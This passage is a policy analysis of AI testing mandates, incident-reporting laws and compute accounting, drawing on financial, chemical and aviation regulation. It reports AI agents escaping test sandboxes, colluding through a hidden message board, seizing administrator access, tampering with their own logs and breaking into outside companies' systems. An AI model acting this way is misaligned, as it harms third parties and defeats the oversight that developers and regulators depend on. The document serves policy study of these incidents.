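The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 would give a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release, and authority to set enforceable standards. On September 29 Sen. Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to get his bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats. Sen. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, so the Senate never voted on the merits (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill did not yet have a number (Roll Call, 2026, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*).

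Warner had introduced a milder bill in July, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require developers to give the NSA their weights and the software to run them at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that a developer could then go ahead even if the NSA had not finished testing, and that the bill has no procedure for disputes over results. The bill would mainly let the government learn what a model can do, and would give it no power to delay release beyond the 21 days.

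Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Access or testing | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Voluntary, up to 30 days | NSA and other agencies | No |
| Warner's July bill | Mandatory, at least 21 days | NSA | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Mandatory evaluations | Independent organizations | Yes |
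| MONITOR Act | Mandatory evaluations | Independent organizations | Yes, release requires approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. That would address a gap, because some of the 2026 incidents in which models broke into outside systems happened during the developers' own testing. But most of the act's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for several new generations of models to appear.

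Supporters of voluntary access argue that it is quicker to set up and easier to change, and that companies share more with a partner than with a regulator. The Commerce Department's CAISI added three major developers to its testing agreements in May without any new law, which supports the point about speed. The White House said overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" because he thought Warner's bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He also wanted a federal standard to deal with differing state laws, and he stressed the race with China.

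Concern about losing ground to China is a much stronger argument against a long approval process than against a duty to give testers access. A developer can hand over a finished model while it prepares the launch, and if the launch goes ahead on schedule whatever the testers find, a Chinese rival gains very little. The five senators instead use competition with China as an argument against sudden, unexplained restrictions, which they think push customers toward Chinese models. They mention that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the Anthropic suspension. One share price is weak evidence, but businesses do avoid suppliers whose service may be cut off without warning.

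Opponents of voluntary access mostly object that companies set its limits. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told the Senate that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", in a letter published in September by ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Sen. Brian Schatz asked whether companies preparing enormous stock market launches would put safety ahead of the share price. In July, Sen. Mark Warner compared mandatory testing to safety rules for drugs and cars (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). The comparison is only partly apt, because AI testers, unlike drug regulators, often don't know even roughly what a successful test looks like.

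Some Republicans also favor a mandate. Sen. Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would put testing under the Energy Department and fine companies at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Warner's July bill sets the minimum at $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so Warner's minimum would cost it less than 0.4% of its revenue while the model stayed on sale, and Hawley's a little under 4%. Neither minimum would deter a company determined to launch, though a court could impose a larger fine.

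Senators from both parties had also discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The negotiators considered a federal power to block unsafe models and wanted to override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The talks had stalled by the day Cruz objected (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

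### What the EU can demand

The European Commission can compel testing under the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce any large-scale risks they find. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover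 or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, that is up to $300 million.

These powers are strong, but most apply after a model reaches the market. A developer needs no approval to launch in Europe, and the Act does not cover research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

That exclusion matters now because of the test incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers say the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's summary of a Euronews report. The Commission nevertheless plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg.

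The Commission could reply, based on the Act's wording, that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that a model that attacks a real company has reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and a model that escapes from a simulation was not being tested that way. A better reply seems to be that the duty to reduce large-scale risks expressly covers risks from a model's development, and that those words would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. A court could still read them as applying only to models that the developer later sells. An explicit rule on testing and internal use would be safer than relying on either reading.

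### Investment banks that could leave their supervisor

Wall Street has tried opt-in supervision on a large scale. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the trading subsidiaries of the big investment banks but had no legal power over their parent companies. The EU was about to require foreign financial groups to be supervised as a whole, either at home or in Europe. If a bank let the SEC supervise its parent company, the SEC let it use its own risk models to calculate how much capital its trading subsidiary needed, which usually meant less capital.

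Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley all joined the program. They reported regularly, opened their books to examiners and agreed to keep capital and cash reserves above set levels. The program succeeded in giving the SEC information about companies it had no power to inspect.

The SEC's inspector general examined the program in September 2008, six months after Bear Stearns collapsed. He found that staff had noticed warning signs at Bear Stearns, including a heavy concentration in mortgage securities, high leverage and weak risk management, but had not made the bank reduce these risks. It had about $33 of assets for each dollar of shareholders' money, so a 3% fall in their value would have wiped the shareholders out. The SEC had also let some banks into the program before its inspectors had finished reviewing them.

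By then the program had almost no members left. JPMorgan had bought Bear Stearns, Lehman had gone bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to be sold, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision. SEC chairman Christopher Cox closed the program the day after the report appeared. He said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He also said the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the program from the start.

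Cox had an incentive to blame the program's voluntary design instead of his own staff. Bear Stearns was meeting the program's capital and liquidity requirements when it failed, so making the same rules compulsory might not have saved it. Washington Mutual, a bank under mandatory supervision, failed in the same week that Cox spoke. The case is still a warning for voluntary AI testing, because the SEC had the access and competent staff that voluntary testers usually ask for, and its staff found the danger. But the SEC wasn't willing to impose a costly change on a company that could leave the program.

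### Chemicals: asking for data and requiring it

In the late 1990s the US government knew little about the safety of common chemicals. A 1998 EPA review covered about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in quantities of at least a million pounds a year. It found that only 7% had a full set of publicly available basic safety data and 43% had none. The agency could order tests only after showing that a chemical might be risky or that people were widely exposed to it. It had used this power on only about 200 chemicals in more than twenty years.

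That year the EPA, the industry and the campaign group Environmental Defense started the High Production Volume Challenge. Companies volunteered to "sponsor" chemicals by publishing existing data and filling the gaps. They eventually sponsored more than 2,200, about ten times as many as the EPA had covered using its legal power. But the work ran years past its deadline, and a couple of hundred chemicals found no sponsor. The EPA went back to using its legal power for these, and its first rule, in 2006, covered 17 of them.

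The EU shifted the burden of proof to companies. Under the "no data, no market" rule in its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with safety data before selling it. By the final deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000. The comparison somewhat favors REACH, since its threshold is about 450 times lower and it requires less data for small quantities, but registration was still a legal requirement.

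In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 of the dossiers and found important information missing from 211, or 74%. It had picked files it suspected were weak, so the share across all dossiers was probably lower, but a German government screening of high-volume chemicals had also found more than half deficient. Companies could get a registration number for filling in the required fields, and the law at first required the agency to examine only 5% of dossiers in each tonnage band, a minimum the EU later raised to 20%.

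### Which parts of testing need a duty

The chemical cases suggest a problem with the simplest kind of AI testing law, which would require every developer to file its own results. Companies would all file something, but a regulator without the staff to check the filings would collect a large archive of weak evidence. Requiring developers to give government testers access avoids much of this problem because the testers produce the data themselves. It also covers the developer least likely to let testers in under the voluntary agreements, whose model may be the one that most needs testing.

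Evaluators' access to models is therefore the strongest candidate for a legal requirement, which should set a minimum period and include a version of the model without its safeguards. This would be a small burden on a careful company, and in Britain access has been late or missing often enough to show that companies can't be relied on to grant it voluntarily when a launch is close. The tests themselves are better left out of the statute, because evaluators have to rewrite them as models improve and a fixed list would soon be out of date. Fixing ordinary flaws needs less compulsion because developers have generally wanted to fix them.

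Delay is different because it costs the developer money just when it has most to gain from going ahead. The SEC's inspectors are the best evidence that knowledge alone won't produce a costly change, and the June suspension of Anthropic's models is a fair example of what happens when a government improvises such a change. A power to delay needs a stated standard, a time limit and a quick appeal, and somebody other than the testers should probably hold it. Companies will be more guarded once a bad result can stop a launch, but this matters less if the testers already have a right to the model and don't depend on the company to volunteer what it knows.

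## Reporting incidents and near misses

Some of the most serious AI failures of 2026 happened during safety testing. AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) left their developers' test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Outsiders could easily have missed these break-ins. Anthropic's models broke into three organizations, and the two that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed until it told them.

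The public learns of such failures largely from the company with the most to lose from the news, so reporting is a natural candidate for a legal duty. California already requires it, but state officials say the requirement did not cover the worst of these incidents. Older reporting duties have also gone wrong, producing too many reports in banking and too few in chemicals.

### From a failure to a lesson

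A failure helps others avoid the same mistake only if someone notices it, judges how serious it is, tells the people who need to know, works out the cause and publishes a lesson they can use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, after OpenAI's staff had noticed several warning signs and misjudged them. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

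- Around May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, an alert led responders to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they knew about, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.
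- On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

The agents had been exchanging messages for about two weeks before anyone at OpenAI noticed. Later misjudgments probably mattered more than this delay, which the Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) emphasizes. In early July, the managers responsible for incident response did not understand what the messages meant, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

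At least one other developer did learn from the incident. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own hacking evaluations for similar incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organization's systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic had the records for about three months but found the problem only after learning from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for.

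Anthropic later reran one of the scenarios as a simulation with two newer models. Both took harmful actions much less often than the original model, but still at rates the company called concerning. A developer needs a fairly detailed account of the original failure to run the same check. Early accounts of the Hugging Face breach varied a lot in detail. Fortune (2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page report with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it, although OpenAI later published a full technical report.

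### Who disclosed what, and when

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached outside systems | July 8–13 | From April |
| Developer discovered it | July 19–20 | July 23–24 |
| Private notice | July 20 | July 27 |
| Public disclosure | July 21 | July 30 |
| What prompted disclosure | Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16 | OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records |

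Anthropic's disclosure was more voluntary than OpenAI's, since the victims were unaware and no reporter seems to have been asking. OpenAI (2026) also came forward without a legal order, but it had less choice. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the public and law enforcement (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI soon.

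*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta admitted to a case of its own in early August. In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it months later when Reuters reported the connection, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. The outlet adds that California's reporting law covered none of these incidents.

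OpenAI told the victims within one day of understanding what had happened, and Anthropic within three. A legal deadline could hardly have made them faster. The long delays were between the break-ins and their discovery. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten those delays, and may even reward a company for not looking for break-ins.

### Learning and accountability

Reporting serves both learning and accountability, and these purposes conflict. People learn most from a failure when those involved describe their own mistakes freely, as when an engineer admits that she saw an alert and let the test continue. Accountability requires someone to establish who was at fault and impose a penalty. If the engineer and her employer expect her account to be used for that, both have good reason to say less.

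The outside review of the Hugging Face breach shows how a company can let others learn from an incident while avoiding scrutiny of its own conduct. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, study how its agents behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. But Mission Local reports that the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Their review covered June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Other developers could learn a good deal from the review about how agents collude, but it gave the public little basis for deciding whether OpenAI's managers had been careless.

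California's attorney general has tried to fill that gap in court. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes a complaint filed on November 16 that accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of deceiving the public. The state alleges that OpenAI's officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details. It seeks repayment of losses, a court order against the practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would total only about $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organizations. It also said the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab has found.

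Lawyers at other AI companies will notice that the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, which is a fair argument for protecting some kinds of report. But the state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and blog posts. If that is true, the company was already withholding details before anyone sued, and a promise of leniency might not have changed much. A coalition of state attorneys general has pressed OpenAI both for more transparency and for protection of employees who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

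### What three laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents".

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
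| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | Largely the same list | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
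| Publication | Annual anonymized summary | Annual report by the office | None required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists California's four triggers for reporting an incident. The first three are unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The fourth trigger, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to a California State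 Assembly analysis, amendments narrowed some of the triggers to cases of actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The Hugging Face breach killed and injured nobody, so only the fourth trigger could apply. California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold", but fuller reports have since made that less clear. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, and some agents also tried to tamper with their own logs. OpenAI would answer that these attempts never affected the records its monitors see. Officials would also have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the law contains little guidance on how to judge that.

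New York's law has a shorter deadline but uses nearly the same definition, so it probably wouldn't have covered the incident either.

The EU's reporting duty comes closer to covering this incident. Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, which a regulator might call serious harm to property. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Under the code, a developer should file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, which for OpenAI meant by July 25. But the exemption for research before release makes it uncertain whether the Act's reporting duty applies, as it does for the Act's testing rules. The exemption would be a weaker defense for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved,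 which OpenAI had apparently already released, than for the research prototype that did most of the damage. The Commission also couldn't yet fine anyone in July.

A report could have helped prevent the harm only if the laws had covered OpenAI's discovery of July 5, when its own system was compromised but no outsider had suffered serious harm. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Even with the shorter deadline, an official would have had to read the report and recognize the danger within days, which may be too much to expect because OpenAI's own managers had not recognized it.

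No official figures yet show how well California's reporting duty works. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual anonymized summaries by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A count of zero in the first summary could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that companies didn't report incidents.

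The public won't see the individual reports either. The office can share them, with redactions if it chooses, with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it can't release them in response to public records requests (CalMatters, 2025). This secrecy encourages candor less than it could, because the statute does not bar prosecutors from using a report against the company that filed it.

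California separately requires large developers to send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But each summary reflects the company's own view of its risks, so a company that has misjudged an alert will probably repeat the mistake in its summary.

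Lawmakers are already reconsidering the reporting triggers. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks the vetoed one would have covered the breach.

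The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, has the same gap as California's law. Its sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only of events outside "structured testing". The breach happened inside a structured test. The drafters probably saw testing as the place where models should be allowed to misbehave, which is reasonable as long as the misbehavior stays inside the test.

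The argument against wider triggers is that officials could receive more reports than they can handle. California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state never meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. Banking regulators have decades of experience with excessive reporting.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. They normally have 30 days to file, and they may not tell the customer. The law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report. Regulators can fine them for missing a crime, but filing too many reports carries almost no penalty. Banks and similar institutions filed about 81,000 reports in 1997 and about 567,000 in 2006. In the 2023 fiscal year, all the businesses covered by the rules, which by then included casinos and money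 transfer firms, filed about 4.6 million.

The economist Előd Takáts modeled the problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank knows more than the government about how suspicious a transaction is, but cannot prove how suspicious it judged the transaction to be. The government fines the bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be criminal. If the fine is small, the bank reports too little. As the fine rises, the bank starts reporting transactions it considers probably innocent, until it reports nearly everything and the reports carry no information.

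A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. Let q be the chance that a transaction is criminal, d the chance that the authorities catch a crime the bank failed to report, F the fine and c the cost of filing a report. The bank files when

q × d × F > c.

Suppose filing costs $100 and d is 10%. Out of 10,000 transactions, 100 are very suspicious (a 50% chance of crime), 1,000 are slightly odd (2%) and 8,900 look ordinary (0.2%).

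| Fine | Bank reports if q is above | Reports filed | Share involving crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10% | 100 | 50% |
| $100,000 | 1% | 1,100 | 6% |
| $1 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

If investigators have time for 100 reports and cannot tell which ones the bank took seriously, they find about 50 crimes when the fine is smallest and about one when it is largest. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In the example, raising the cost of filing to $10,000 would restore the 10% cutoff even with a $1 million fine.

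The real system is probably less wasteful than the model implies. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. That figure may understate how often reports are used, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, and the trade group wants lighter reporting duties. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found in 2020 that more than 72% had used bank reports of this and related kinds in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report that nobody reads when it arrives may still be useful years later, if its subject becomes a suspect.

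AI incident reporting is far from producing too many reports. Only a handful of companies would file, and if five companies each had 80 cases a year, the number California alleges OpenAI had in total, they would file 400 reports. Takáts's warning matters more for choosing what triggers a report. If a law imposed heavy fines for failing to report any "sign of loss of control", companies would have reason to send in every odd log entry, and a small office could not tell which entries had worried them.

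### Chemical companies that reported too little

Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The company itself judges whether its information meets that standard, and for years the EPA had little way of knowing what was in corporate files.

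In 1991 the agency invited companies to join an audit program in which they would search their files and hand over anything they should have reported. They would pay a fixed $15,000 for each study involving effects on people and $6,000 for any other study, up to $1 million per company. More than 100 companies joined and turned over more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The cap greatly changed companies' incentives to report. The ordinary penalty was up to $25,000 a day for each violation, so reporting a study held back for a year could in theory cost a company about $9 million, and the potential penalty grew with the delay. Under the program, a company reached the cap after 167 animal studies, and reporting more did not increase its penalty.

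The number of studies overstates how much danger companies had concealed. Companies had disagreed with the EPA about what counted as a substantial risk, and once a company had reached the penalty cap, it could submit doubtful cases without paying more. Still, the duty to report had existed for about 14 years, and the EPA received thousands of these documents only when it limited the penalties for companies that came forward.

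DuPont's handling of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon, shows that a company's safety findings can stay hidden from regulators for years. In 1981 the company found PFOA in umbilical cord blood from an employee's baby, which suggested that the chemical passed from mother to child. By 1991 it knew that PFOA in local drinking water exceeded its own safety guideline. The EPA alleged that DuPont reported neither finding when the law required it. The agency learned of them through a lawyer who was suing the company and wrote to the EPA in 2001.

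DuPont settled in 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty, at the time the largest the EPA had obtained in an administrative case, and promised another $6.25 million for environmental projects. The total equaled between five and six hours of DuPont's sales that year. As with any legal duty, compliance with a reporting duty depends heavily on a company's conscience if the company can expect to hide a finding for 20 years and then pay a few hours' revenue.

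The two industries differ mostly in what the authorities could discover on their own. Investigators who uncover a money launderer can check whether his bank reported him, so a bank that stays silent risks being caught. Nobody outside DuPont knew that a blood test existed. AI developers' internal test logs are much more like DuPont's files than like bank transactions, although an agent that damages an outsider's systems may leave evidence there that the authorities can find.

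### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding the approach instructions. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's pilots.

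The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975 so that such warnings would spread. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA brought in NASA, which has no power to punish them. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA a report. To qualify for protection, a pilot must file within ten days.
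2. NASA's analysts read it, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove names and other identifying details.
3. They send urgent hazards to the FAA or the industry, and add the anonymous report to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension. It also may not use the report itself as evidence.

The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes and accidents, and the FAA waives penalties only for people with no recorded violation in the previous five years. Around 100,000 reports come in each year, most of them from pilots.

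Accident reporting is separate and compulsory. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident involving death, serious injury or substantial damage, and of certain serious malfunctions. The Board investigates about 1,200 accidents a year. It can't punish anyone, and litigants can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a damages suit. The FAA and the courts can still pursue the people responsible, but they have to build their own case.

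The voluntary system's effect on safety is hard to measure. Accident rates have fallen a great deal since 1976, but engines, navigation and training have also improved over that time. The reports cannot show whether a hazard is becoming more common, because people choose what to report and some file mainly for the protection. They do show that professionals will describe their own errors in large numbers if someone other than the enforcer receives the report and the reporter gains something from filing it.

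### Applying this to AI

AI law could follow aviation in requiring reports of serious harm and protecting voluntary reports of near misses. This would work only if lawmakers set the threshold for mandatory reports differently from California. In the Hugging Face breach, a company lost private code and had to rebuild its defenses, so it was more than a near miss. Yet California's SB 53 did not make it a reportable incident, so reporting it would have been voluntary.

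A better trigger for compulsory reporting would be a model gaining unauthorized access to a system owned by someone outside the company, even during a test. This rule is easy to understand, and developers can apply it without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. It would also produce few reports, since Anthropic found only six such runs among 141,006. The victims should hear within a few days, as they did in July, and a full analysis can follow.

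Near misses are more numerous than incidents and much harder to define. OpenAI found that its models had increasingly learned during training to probe their surroundings and look for shortcuts, and it searched millions of runs for this behavior. A duty to report every case would recreate the banks' problem of too many worthless reports. In a voluntary system, people close to the work can report what surprised them and have little reason to file reports they consider worthless.

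Copying aviation's protections for AI would be difficult, however. Removing a pilot's name from a report makes it anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, so a reader could probably guess from the type of test and the model's abilities which one had filed a report. AI reports would therefore need legal limits on their use more than pilots' reports do. They should also go to a body that neither fines companies nor decides on releases, just as pilots' reports go to NASA, which does not regulate pilots.

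Individual employees should also be able to file reports. In OpenAI's case, the people who saw the agents' messages in May apparently understood more than the managers who handled the July alert, so a company-wide system run by those managers might have produced no reports. California's law already protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, but someone who sees a strange message board in a test log may not think of it as a catastrophic danger.

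Companies worry that any report could be used in a lawsuit, and the California case makes that worry reasonable. Full immunity would go too far, since a developer could file a short report and escape responsibility for whatever its models did next. Aviation's limits are a workable compromise. If OpenAI had reported the July 5 compromise under similar rules, regulators could not have penalized it for that event or used the report against it. The rules would not have protected it for the attack on Hugging Face that followed, and prosecutors could still have examined its logs.

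The EPA's audit program suggests a way to deal with incidents that companies have not found yet. A regulator could ask every large developer to search its old test records, and cap the penalties for anything it reports by a fixed date. Anthropic did such a search without any promise of leniency, but it had a rival's disclosure to compare itself with. A company that expects to find something worse may need the cap, because it has more reason not to look.

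These duties can mostly stay in national law, with governments agreeing on common definitions so that they can compare reports. The exception is an accident that a government wants to hide. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. That September, governments adopted a treaty requiring countries to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross borders. An AI agent that escapes from a military laboratory would raise the same problem, and the laws that California and the EU apply to companies would not require the government that built it to warn anyone.

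## Counting computing power and large training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, running for weeks in a building that uses as much electricity as a town. A developer can keep a strange test result to itself, but other companies hold some of the records of a training run. The chip maker has sales figures, the cloud company has bills and the power company has meter readings. Governments could collect these records and check them against one another.

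*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them.

### What there is to count

Compute is measured in two ways. Training compute, in FLOP, is a rough proxy for what the finished model can do. FLOP per second is the speed of a chip or data center, which limits how large a training run its owner could carry out. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) prefer these two measures to finer ones, such as how fast a chip can access its memory, because those are harder to apply consistently.

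| What to count | Who holds the figure | What a voluntary declaration could omit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Chip designers such as Nvidia, the factories that make the chips, distributors | Resales, and whoever stands behind the first buyer |
| Chips installed | Data center operators; power companies, indirectly | Sites abroad, or chips rented from someone else |
| Operations in one training run | The developer; a cloud company knows the chip-hours it billed | Later training stages, or work moved to a second provider |

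Even a seller's figures can be hard to get. When two congressional committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he could not recall how many AI chips the company had sold to Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, or what checks it had made on the firm, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that account, which is openly hostile, and Nvidia presumably has the sales figure. But a seller's records usually cover only the first buyer, and smuggling happens after that sale. Huang did not deny that smuggling had occurred, though in 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion."

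Dille reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) that Nvidia announced larger export-control programs as Huang prepared to testify. The timing suggests that the company's voluntary efforts are a response to pressure from Congress, though the company may be sincere.

### One training run, counted twice

Engineers can estimate the size of a run from the model itself:

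training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the word-sized pieces of text it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which makes six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

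6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The second estimate comes from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, would need about 52 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak, since they spend much of their time waiting for data. At that rate, they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second together and finish in 4.5 million seconds.

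Suppose the developer wants to stay below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It declares a model with 100 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 9 × 10^24. The cloud company's bills show 20,000 chips for 52 days, or 25 million chip-hours. Both can be true only if the chips ran at 10% of their peak, which would be very poor for an experienced team. The mismatch could also have an innocent explanation, such as crashed runs, experiments or a second model trained in the same weeks. An examiner would have good reason to ask for the logs, but would need to read them before drawing a conclusion.

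The check works only if the two figures come from different people. A developer that supplies both can claim it used 5,000 chips when it used 20,000, and still make the two figures agree.

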